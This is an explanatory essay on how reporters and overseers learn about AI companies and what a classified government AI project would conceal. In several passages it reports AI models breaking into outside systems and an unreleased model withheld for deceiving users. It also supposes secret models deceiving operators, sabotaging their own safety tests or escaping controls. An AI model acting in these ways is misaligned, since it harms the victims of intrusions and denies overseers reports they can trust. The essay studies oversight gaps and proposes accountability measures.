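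Some evaluators now work inside the companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face break-in for OpenAI and published a detailed report in late August. Anthropic then hired METR to examine the Claude incidents. Their initial agreement ran for eight weeks and let Anthropic's employees share confidential information with the investigators. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

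Altman had promised something similar in September. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined piece of work. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said the program fell far short of the promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily admitted credible groups to do useful work, but agreed that the groups lacked the employee-level access Altman had described.

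The companies also influence when the findings appear. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time for the company to fix problems before the assessors publish. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could use, but harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a warning, because publishing that would not help anyone exploit it.

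### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators rely on employees who will talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings. On October 9, OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

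The researchers gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, who had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, said the company told him he was losing his job over how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to inspection, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

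In the same letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of a leak to The Information, a technology news site. They wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time and that their former colleagues could no longer tell what was acceptable.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute because OpenAI has not published the messages or said which rule the researchers broke. It could have a good reason to keep the messages private if they contain sensitive information. OpenAI's agreement with METR the following month suggests it was not trying to shut METR out completely. But even if OpenAI is right about these three researchers, the firings could make employees more cautious with evaluators. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, treated the firings as evidence against letting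 AI companies supervise themselves.

### Courts, financial filings and public tests

Lawsuits can make public documents that a company would not otherwise publish. In a copyright case that authors brought against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup found in June 2025 that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. He also described how it bought printed books in bulk, cut off their bindings and scanned them. The Washington Post reported that court papers made public in January 2026 gave the scanning project's internal name, Project Panama, and included a planning document in which Anthropic said it did not want people to know about the project.

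Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced sworn testimony about the board's brief removal of Sam Altman in November 2023. Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, testified to writing a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. Reporters had spent almost two years trying to find out why the board acted, but the testimony became public only in November 2025. Lawsuits are slow and mainly bring out facts that matter to the dispute. A copyright case, for example, may reveal where the training data came from but nothing about a failed safety test.

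Financial filings reveal less but come out regularly. OpenAI was a private company in October 2025, so it did not have to publish its accounts. Microsoft did, and it reported that its investment in OpenAI had reduced its quarterly profit by $3.1 billion. The Register used that figure and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI to estimate that OpenAI had lost about $11.5 billion in the quarter.

Anyone can also test a model that is open to the public, without an employee having to risk a job by leaking information. When Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about subjects such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The programmer Simon Willison repeated the test and published what he saw, and the Associated Press reported it. Tests like this show what a model does but not whether the company intended it, and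 the company can change the model before another reporter tries to repeat them.

### What a company can do to a source

Dismissal is the quickest penalty. Most American employers can fire someone without giving a reason, unless a law protects what the employee did. A threat to an employee's equity can be stronger, since the equity may be worth many years' salary and the employee may need the company's permission to sell it. OpenAI used equity in its old exit agreements to keep people quiet after they left.

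A company can also sue a source for breaching a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that the company has taken reasonable steps to protect. Federal trade secret law lets a judge order the source to stop and award damages, up to three times the ordinary amount if the violation was willful and malicious. An unreleased model's design would probably qualify as a trade secret. It is less clear whether an embarrassing safety test would, though a company could argue that competitors would learn something from it.

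The same law protects people who confidentially tell a government official or a lawyer about a suspected crime, but not people who tell a reporter. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges over trade secrets, but they would have to prove that the defendant meant to give an economic benefit to someone other than the owner, an intent that fits a competitor's spy much better than a worried engineer.

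Trade secret lawsuits in AI have mostly involved competitors. In August 2025, for example, xAI sued a former engineer whom it accused of taking secrets about Grok to a new job at OpenAI. Suing a reporter's source would bring more attention to the story and let the source's lawyers demand internal documents, so a company may prefer to fire the source.

Companies have little power to stop publication. In 1999 Ford asked a federal judge in Michigan to stop Robert Lane, who ran a website about its cars, from publishing internal documents that employees had leaked to him. The judge thought Lane might have broken trade secret law, but refused to issue the order because it would have been a prior restraint. A trial court's decision does not bind other judges, but the reasoning follows the Pentagon Papers case. An AI company would have trouble showing more urgent harm than the government did in 1971.

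### Whistleblower laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the main state whistleblower law for employees of the largest AI developers. It bars developers from punishing certain employees, or binding them by contract to silence, if those employees reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's safety rules. Employees who face retaliation can sue. The biggest developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel.

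The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who saw an alarming result might not qualify. A catastrophic risk means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Older California law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking, but it may not cover reports of dangerous decisions that are legal.

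SB 53 also protects employees only if they take their concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include reporters or outside evaluators, so the law as worded would probably not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR, however serious the subject.

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which the Senate sent to a committee. As introduced, the bill would protect employees and contractors who report problems to Congress, regulators, law enforcement or their own managers. It would cover reports that a company failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if no law had been broken. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, and companies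 could not make staff sign these rights away.

Neither measure would protect someone who gave a reporter classified information. California cannot excuse a federal crime, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". The federal bill does not make journalists authorized recipients or change the Espionage Act. An employee of an AI company with government contracts might therefore have much better protection for reporting a commercial project than a classified one.

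### What reporters still miss

Reporters know least about models that companies have not released. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model tended to deceive users. Outsiders could not have discovered this by testing the public version of ChatGPT. The Australian breach and one of Anthropic's break-ins also came from internal models. Anthropic did not name its research model but described it as roughly as capable as Mythos 5.

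AI companies use some models internally before releasing them, and the public sees only part of how they decide this is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on unreleased models and on the review before a model goes into internal use. The report is unusually detailed, but it identifies one system only as "Model 2", and Anthropic redacts parts of its risk reports.

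SB 53 requires the largest developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so reporters cannot obtain them through a records request. Developers must also publish safety documents, but they may redact them to protect trade secrets or national security, and must describe what they removed and why.

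Many incidents also fall below the level at which SB 53 requires a report. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, though it includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. Copying files from a statistics website would probably not count. When a developer must report an incident, it normally has 15 days to tell the state, and the public records exemption also covers those reports.

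Finding an incident can take more computing power and access to data than any newsroom has. After discovering its fourth break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It reported no other cases as serious, but only people with access to the transcripts can check that. The company itself had missed the January break-in for seven months and found it only while gathering files for METR.

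## What reporters could learn about a classified AI effort

A government that wanted to keep AI work secret could arrange it in at least three ways, and reporters would lose different sources in each:

- A company sells its model to the government, which keeps secret what it does with the model. The public can usually buy the same model or one much like it.
- A company develops a model for the government as a classified project in its own buildings, where cleared staff work near colleagues who have no clearance.
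- The government runs the project itself, as it ran the Manhattan Project, with researchers it hires or borrows from companies.

Companies already sell models for classified use. Outsiders can't be sure whether the US government also has a classified project to develop a leading model, inside a company or in its own laboratories.

### Which sources would remain

The table lists the sources that reporters now use to cover AI companies and estimates how a classified project would affect each. "Open" means that reporters could use the source much as they do today, "narrower" means that some information would still come out lawfully, and "closed" means that nobody could lawfully supply the information. Most entries are inferences from the rules, because no court has applied those rules to a classified AI project.

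| Source | Model sold for classified use | Classified project in a company | Government project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and documents | Open for the product. Closed for its secret use, under secrecy agreements and the Espionage Act. | Narrower. The same rules bind cleared staff, but their colleagues may notice things. | Closed, under the same rules. |
| Company reports | Open for the product. Closed for its secret use. | Closed unless officials approve, under contract terms. | No company reports. Officials decide what to release. |
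| People the model harms | Open | Open | Open |
| Outside evaluators | Open for the product. | Narrower. Evaluators need clearances and permission to publish. | Narrower, for the same reason. |
| Lawsuits | Narrower, under the state secrets privilege. | Narrower, for the same reason. | Narrower, for the same reason. |
| Financial filings | Open | Narrower. Securities rules keep classified details out. | No filings. Part of the federal budget is secret too. |
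| Tests by the public | Open for the public version. | Closed. Outsiders have no access. | Closed. Outsiders have no access. |
| Federal records requests | Narrower, under the exemption for classified records. | Narrower, for the same reason. | Narrower, for the same reason. |

The entry for staff at a company project is "narrower" because employees outside the project would notice if colleagues moved behind a locked door, stopped talking about their work, or took over a large share of the company's computers. The Espionage Act can apply to people without clearances, as the case against two pro-Israel lobbyists showed. But prosecutors would struggle to prove that an employee who described empty desks knew that this was national defense information.

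Secrecy would restrict company reports more. The standard security form attached to the Pentagon's classified contracts forbids contractors to release any information about the contract, even unclassified information, without official approval. A company would therefore need approval to publish a system card or an incident report about a classified model.

The state secrets privilege limits what reporters can learn from lawsuits. It lets the government keep evidence out of court if disclosing it would endanger national security. The Supreme Court recognized the privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after three widows sued over the crash of an Air Force bomber. The justices let the Air Force withhold its accident report without reading it themselves. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and revealed very little about the secret equipment on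 board. The privilege can also stop a dispute between the government and a contractor. In 2011 the Court refused to decide part of a lawsuit over a canceled stealth aircraft because the answer depended on secrets.

Financial filings can reveal that a secret program exists. In July 2025 Lockheed Martin told investors that it had lost $950 million on a classified program in its aeronautics division, but did not describe it. A large AI company might have to report a similar loss, but reporters would still have to find out what went wrong.

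People harmed by a secret model have promised the government nothing, so no secrecy rule stops them from talking to reporters. They may still have little to tell, because they may not notice a break-in, as two of Claude's victims did not, or may blame an ordinary spy agency. Officials could also keep a secret model off the internet.

### Google employees and Project Maven

In March 2018 Gizmodo reported that Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. The Pentagon had announced Maven a year earlier, but Google had kept quiet about its part and worked as a subcontractor to a much lesser-known firm. Google employees had been arguing about the project on an internal mailing list, and some of them talked to reporters. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned.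 In June Google said it would not renew the contract.

Reporters also obtained emails about how to present the deal. In one, Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist of Google's cloud business, advised colleagues to avoid "at ALL COSTS" any mention of AI.

Google's work on Maven became public about six months after the company won it, far sooner than any of the CIA and NSA programs that reporters exposed between 1975 and 2013. This was probably mainly because Google was keeping a business secret. The company said the project used unclassified data, so an employee who forwarded an email risked being fired but not imprisoned. Thousands of people could also follow the argument inside the company. If Maven had been a compartmented contract, most of them would not have known enough to protest.

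That June, Bloomberg reported that nine Google engineers had also refused to build a security feature that would have isolated some of the company's computers from outside networks. Google needed the feature to compete for more sensitive military work. The engineers could object openly because Google had to rely on ordinary staff to prepare for secret contracts. This suggests that dissenters have their best chance to speak before a project becomes classified, when they know the company's plans but have not yet signed a government secrecy agreement.

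### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

On January 3, 2026, American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Six weeks later, The Wall Street Journal reported that the forces had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with the data company Palantir. The newspaper cited people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* reported that Claude's role was still unclear.

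Anthropic may not have known either. According to Scientific American, one of its executives asked Palantir whether the raid had involved Anthropic's technology, and the question alarmed the Pentagon. Anthropic has denied that it meant to express disapproval of any particular operation.

Anthropic was already negotiating with the Pentagon over what the military could do with Claude. It refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that fire without human involvement, while other developers accepted the Pentagon's standard of "all lawful use", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). On February 27 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage military systems. The Pentagon canceled a $200 million contract, and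 OpenAI agreed to supply its own technology, Newsday reported.

Anthropic sued in two courts, and reporters learned more about the arrangement from the lawsuits than they had from their sources. In April Anthropic told the appeals court in Washington that it had no visibility into Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it, and no way to shut it down, Axios (2026) reported. At a hearing in the San Francisco case, a government lawyer did not dispute that the company was unable to alter a deployed model, according to S&P Global.

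These statements point to a gap in the reporting on models sold for classified use. When Claude breaks into a system during Anthropic's own tests, the company can search the transcripts and publish what it finds. If Claude made a serious mistake on a military network, Anthropic would presumably have no transcript and might never hear about it. The military might not recognize the mistake, because it knows less than Anthropic about how the model behaves elsewhere. This is an inference from the filings, and the Pentagon may well have its own procedures for finding such failures.

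The San Francisco judge ruled in August that the designation was illegal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge rules War Department's designation of Anthropic as a national security risk was illegal*. On September 25 the Washington court reached the opposite result in a separate case under a different statute. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority". Judge Karen Henderson, who had said in May that she saw no evidence of malice by the company, dissented. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October.

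The public learned this much because the government and its supplier quarreled. Both sides had reasons to talk to reporters, and Anthropic needed to explain itself in court. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting their competitor. A supplier happy with its contract would have had little reason to tell anyone about it. The September ruling may discourage other companies from objecting in public, since Anthropic lost its military business and the court let the Pentagon's decision stand.

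### The pause in code-breaking research

In the summer of 2026, AI companies began telling the NSA that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the conversations stayed secret for months. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

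The public learned of this within about a week:

- **November 30.** The Information reported that OpenAI had paused work on possible breakthroughs in cryptography.
- **December 2.** The NSA and several technology companies announced that some important encryption was weaker than experts had believed. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.
- **December 3.** The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused at the NSA's request.
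- **December 5.** The two companies published a joint statement.

By December 7, Reuters had also learned about a pause at Google and about rules the NSA was considering. Geo News carried the Reuters article as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Reuters' two anonymous sources said all three companies had paused, but VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all of them had.

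In the joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, had reported them promptly to the government, and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. They did not mention a pause, so the evidence for one comes from unnamed people.

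The companies also said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. In July, Anthropic had described in some detail how Claude found a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. HAWK was not yet in use, so publishing the attack endangered nobody. The December findings concern encryption that people rely on every day, which is a good reason to disclose less about them.

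Reporters therefore found out that the government had intervened, and roughly why, but not how the attacks worked. The pause was probably harder to hide than the mathematics because it affected people who disagreed with it, and because a researcher can tell a reporter that work has stopped without revealing any of the mathematics. Reuters' sources described frustration among AI researchers and cryptographers, and one complained that Anthropic had lost nearly two months while Chinese models might be only 90 days behind.

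VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thought the government's approach to encryption was smart. If he is right, some secrecy already affects ordinary commercial models. A company could publish a long and accurate system card without mentioning that an intelligence agency had delayed the release.

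### Could the government classify private research?

Under the 2009 executive order, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produced, paid for or controls. When the companies reported the weaknesses, the NSA could classify its own analysis, but that classification would not obviously have covered what the companies' researchers already knew.

The rules the NSA was considering in December could fill this gap. They would require people in the AI industry to hold security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and would give the agency a first look at any significant finding. A researcher who accepted a clearance would have to sign a secrecy agreement, and the NSA could argue that the results were under its control. This is an inference, because Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. One of its sources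 said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work once the government had classified it.

Several existing laws go further in particular areas. Nuclear weapons data is Restricted Data no matter who produces it, so a company whose model worked out a weapon's design probably could not publish it. Officials can impose a secrecy order on a patent application. Export rules can stop a company from sharing technology with foreigners, including its own foreign employees, but they generally exempt published research. In 1999 a federal appeals court in California held that the licensing rules for publishing encryption code were an unconstitutional prior restraint. That decision is not binding, because the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government later relaxed the rules.

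Some people have discussed treating AI research like nuclear research. The investor Marc Andreessen said in a December 2024 podcast that Biden administration officials had told him they could classify the mathematics behind AI, as the government had once classified whole areas of physics. This is his account of a private meeting, and the administration never published such a plan. A report that the State Department commissioned from the consultancy Gladstone AI, published in March 2024, proposed more narrowly that the government consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and someone would need them to copy the model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, published a draft treaty in 2025 that would restrict research into more capable systems.

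An AI version of Restricted Data would be hard to define. The Atomic Energy Act covers "all data concerning" the design of nuclear weapons, and few people outside the government ever needed such data. Similar wording about training powerful models would cover university courses and the daily work of thousands of companies. A court would be more likely to accept a law limited to model weights or to methods of attacking widely used encryption. The government would still have to justify any order blocking publication, and the only judge to approve one under the Atomic Energy Act did so in a ruling that no higher court reviewed.

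Other countries would be free to do the same work. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The cryptographers who defied the NSA in the late 1970s had shown much the same thing. Still, a few months of secrecy may be valuable while companies replace their encryption. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" on this subject.

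### The argument over a state project

The best-known argument for a government AI project is *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him for an alleged leak. He expected AI to match and then far exceed human researchers within a few years, and he thought the companies' security was so weak that China could steal their work. He predicted that the government would take charge by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred leading researchers, strictly vetted and with security clearances, would move to a secure site and work on computers cut off from the internet. He said the government might do this through contracts like those it has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which would make it a classified project inside companies.

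Aschenbrenner thought it would be reckless to leave such a technology to private executives, and wrote, "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise." He thought oversight by the military chain of command, Congress and the courts was imperfect but had survived for two centuries, while a company's chief executive answered to almost nobody.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign its exit agreement, argued the opposite in a 2025 essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. (AGI is AI that can do most things a person can.) He wrote that only a small group inside a secret project would study whether its models were safe, and that its members would probably share the same blind spots. A few leaders would also know far more than everyone else about a source of enormous power. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang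 raised a different objection that year in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They thought satellites would easily detect a Manhattan Project for AI, and that China would respond with sabotage or a race of its own.

Aschenbrenner is right that private companies have weak checks, but the checks he relies on, Congress and the courts, have often failed when a program was secret. Most members of Congress knew almost nothing about the atomic bomb or the NSA's warrantless wiretapping, and courts can do little unless someone knows enough to sue. The incidents of 2026 support Kokotajlo's point about blind spots, since British government researchers found a problem in several companies' models that no single developer could have seen in its own records.

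A project could protect its weights from China without hiding every test result, so it could have some of the security Aschenbrenner wants and much of the openness Kokotajlo wants. Security and openness would conflict when an enemy could learn from a test result how to attack the model.

### What would give a large project away

Training a leading model takes a huge amount of electricity and equipment. Aschenbrenner expected the largest computing cluster of 2030 to use more than a fifth of the power the United States then generated. A cluster that size would be hard to hide from its neighbors. Even much smaller sites leave evidence. In April 2025 environmental lawyers flew over xAI's data center in Memphis and counted 35 gas turbines, although the company had applied for permits for only 15. The research group Epoch AI estimates data centers' capacity from satellite images and local permits,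 partly by examining the cooling equipment.

The NSA could not hide its data center in Bluffdale, Utah. James Bamford described it in *Wired* in 2012, while it was still under construction. When a reporter at *The Salt Lake Tribune* asked for the site's water records, the NSA objected that someone could use them to work out how much computing went on there. A state committee ordered the town to release the records in 2014. Local officials and utilities keep records under their own laws, and they may not know which ones a federal agency would consider sensitive.

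These records can show how big a site is but not what the computers are doing. The government could also avoid building a site by renting space in a commercial one. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI computing for federal agencies, including capacity for Secret and Top Secret work. From outside, a classified training run there would look like any other customer's. Chip purchases may not reveal government use either, since a cloud company can buy the chips and assign them to the government later.

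Researchers are harder to disguise. People in AI often move between a few companies and tend to know one another, so they would gossip if a group of well-known scientists suddenly took unexplained jobs. If researchers suddenly stopped publishing papers, that could be another clue, as it was for the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov in 1942. But AI companies already publish much less of their best work than they once did, so reporters might not notice the change.

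Foreign staff could be important sources. American AI companies employ experts from around the world, and the NSA's rules could force them to restrict some research to Americans or seek exemptions. An expert who loses access to a project knows that it exists, has a reason to be angry, and may never have signed a government secrecy agreement. Restricting a project to cleared citizens may therefore leave more people willing to talk about its existence, even though fewer know its details.

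Other conditions favor secrecy. If AI systems do most of the research, a project may need only a few people who understand the results. With thirty insiders, Grimes's model of how secrets leak gives less than a 4 percent chance of exposure over five years, even with his highest estimate of how often people talk. The project's computers would probably record every file that anyone opened. After five articles appeared, investigators used such records to single out Ian Brinksman, the CIA contractor charged in October, but they might need only one article if there were just thirty suspects.

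Reporters would probably learn fairly soon that a very large classified AI project existed, perhaps within a year or two. This estimate is much less reliable for a modest project in rented computing space. A model that the government bought from a company would be the easiest to discover, because companies often announce such sales.

### Finding out that a model misbehaved

Reporters would have a much harder time learning that a secret model had deceived its operators or ignored their orders. Physical evidence wouldn't help, because a data center uses about the same amount of power whether or not its model misbehaves. A reporter would need test results or transcripts, and only a short list of people would have access to them.

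Even a leaked transcript might not establish what a model was doing. Anthropic's researchers had complete records of the break-ins and still changed their minds about what the models had been doing. A reporter with a few pages from a classified test could not rerun it, examine the many other attempts, or rule out that the testers had told the model to behave that way. Officials could decline to comment on security grounds, possibly with good reason.

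A leaked claim is easier to report if outsiders can check it. If someone leaked a program that broke a common encryption scheme in a few hours, any competent programmer could test it by running it. Checking a claim that a model had quietly sabotaged its own safety tests would require expert judgment, and many of the best experts might hold clearances, which would oblige them to treat the leaked pages as secret and refuse to discuss them.

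Reporters can learn something about a classified model that is also sold commercially, because outsiders can study the commercial version. If that version deceives its users under pressure, the military's copy may do the same, and reporters could at least ask the Pentagon whether it had tested for the problem. But the military might give its copy different instructions or tools the public version lacks, so it could behave better or worse than the commercial version. A model that existed only inside a classified project would have no public version to test.

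In the Maduro and NSA cases, too, reporters learned that something had happened but not the technical details. Their sources in both cases described a decision or a dispute. A hidden test failure may not cause a dispute if the few people who understand it agree to keep quiet.

### What should stay secret, and who could check it

Some of this information should stay secret, at least for a while. A method for breaking widely used encryption could help criminals and foreign spies read private messages until companies replaced the encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI planned to move their own systems to newer encryption standards in the first half of 2027, and many other organizations will take longer. If a powerful model's weights were published, anyone could copy them, and nobody could take them back.

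There is even a case for hiding some misbehavior. If a military model reliably accepts a certain kind of forged message as genuine, an enemy who learned of the flaw could exploit it. But that argument justifies withholding only the details, and only until the flaw is fixed. It is a poor reason to hide from Congress that the model failed a test, or to hide a general flaw from companies whose models may also have it. Officials could also use it as an excuse to conceal an embarrassing failure, and the excuse would be very hard to disprove.

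Outsiders with clearances could check such claims. Congress set up a similar kind of oversight for nuclear weapons plants in 1988, when it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The board's staff hold clearances, and some work permanently at the plants. The board publishes reports on hazards there without revealing weapon designs. It cannot order the Energy Department to act, but the secretary must respond publicly to its formal recommendations. A similar board for AI could inspect a classified project's tests and publish a short account of serious failures. Reporters would then have an official document to ask about, even if they never saw the evidence behind it.

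The board would need staff who understand advanced AI, and the companies pay such people extremely well. It would also need protection from the agency it was inspecting, which could otherwise end an inconvenient inquiry without explanation by revoking an inspector's clearance or classifying the inspector's report. Congress would probably have to give the board its own right of access and set a deadline for publishing an unclassified version of each report.

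Legal protection for disclosure would help if inspectors missed or ignored a problem. Canada's secrecy law gives officials who are permanently bound to secrecy a limited public interest defense. They must show that they revealed a crime by someone acting for the government and that the benefit of disclosure outweighed the harm. They must also have told a senior official and then an independent watchdog, and received no response within a reasonable time, unless they were trying to prevent death or serious injury. These conditions answer much of the American government's objection that a defense would let anyone with a clearance decide which secrets to keep. However, an engineer who revealed that managers had hidden alarming test results could use the defense only if hiding them was a crime, so Congress would also have to make it a crime to conceal such results from inspectors.
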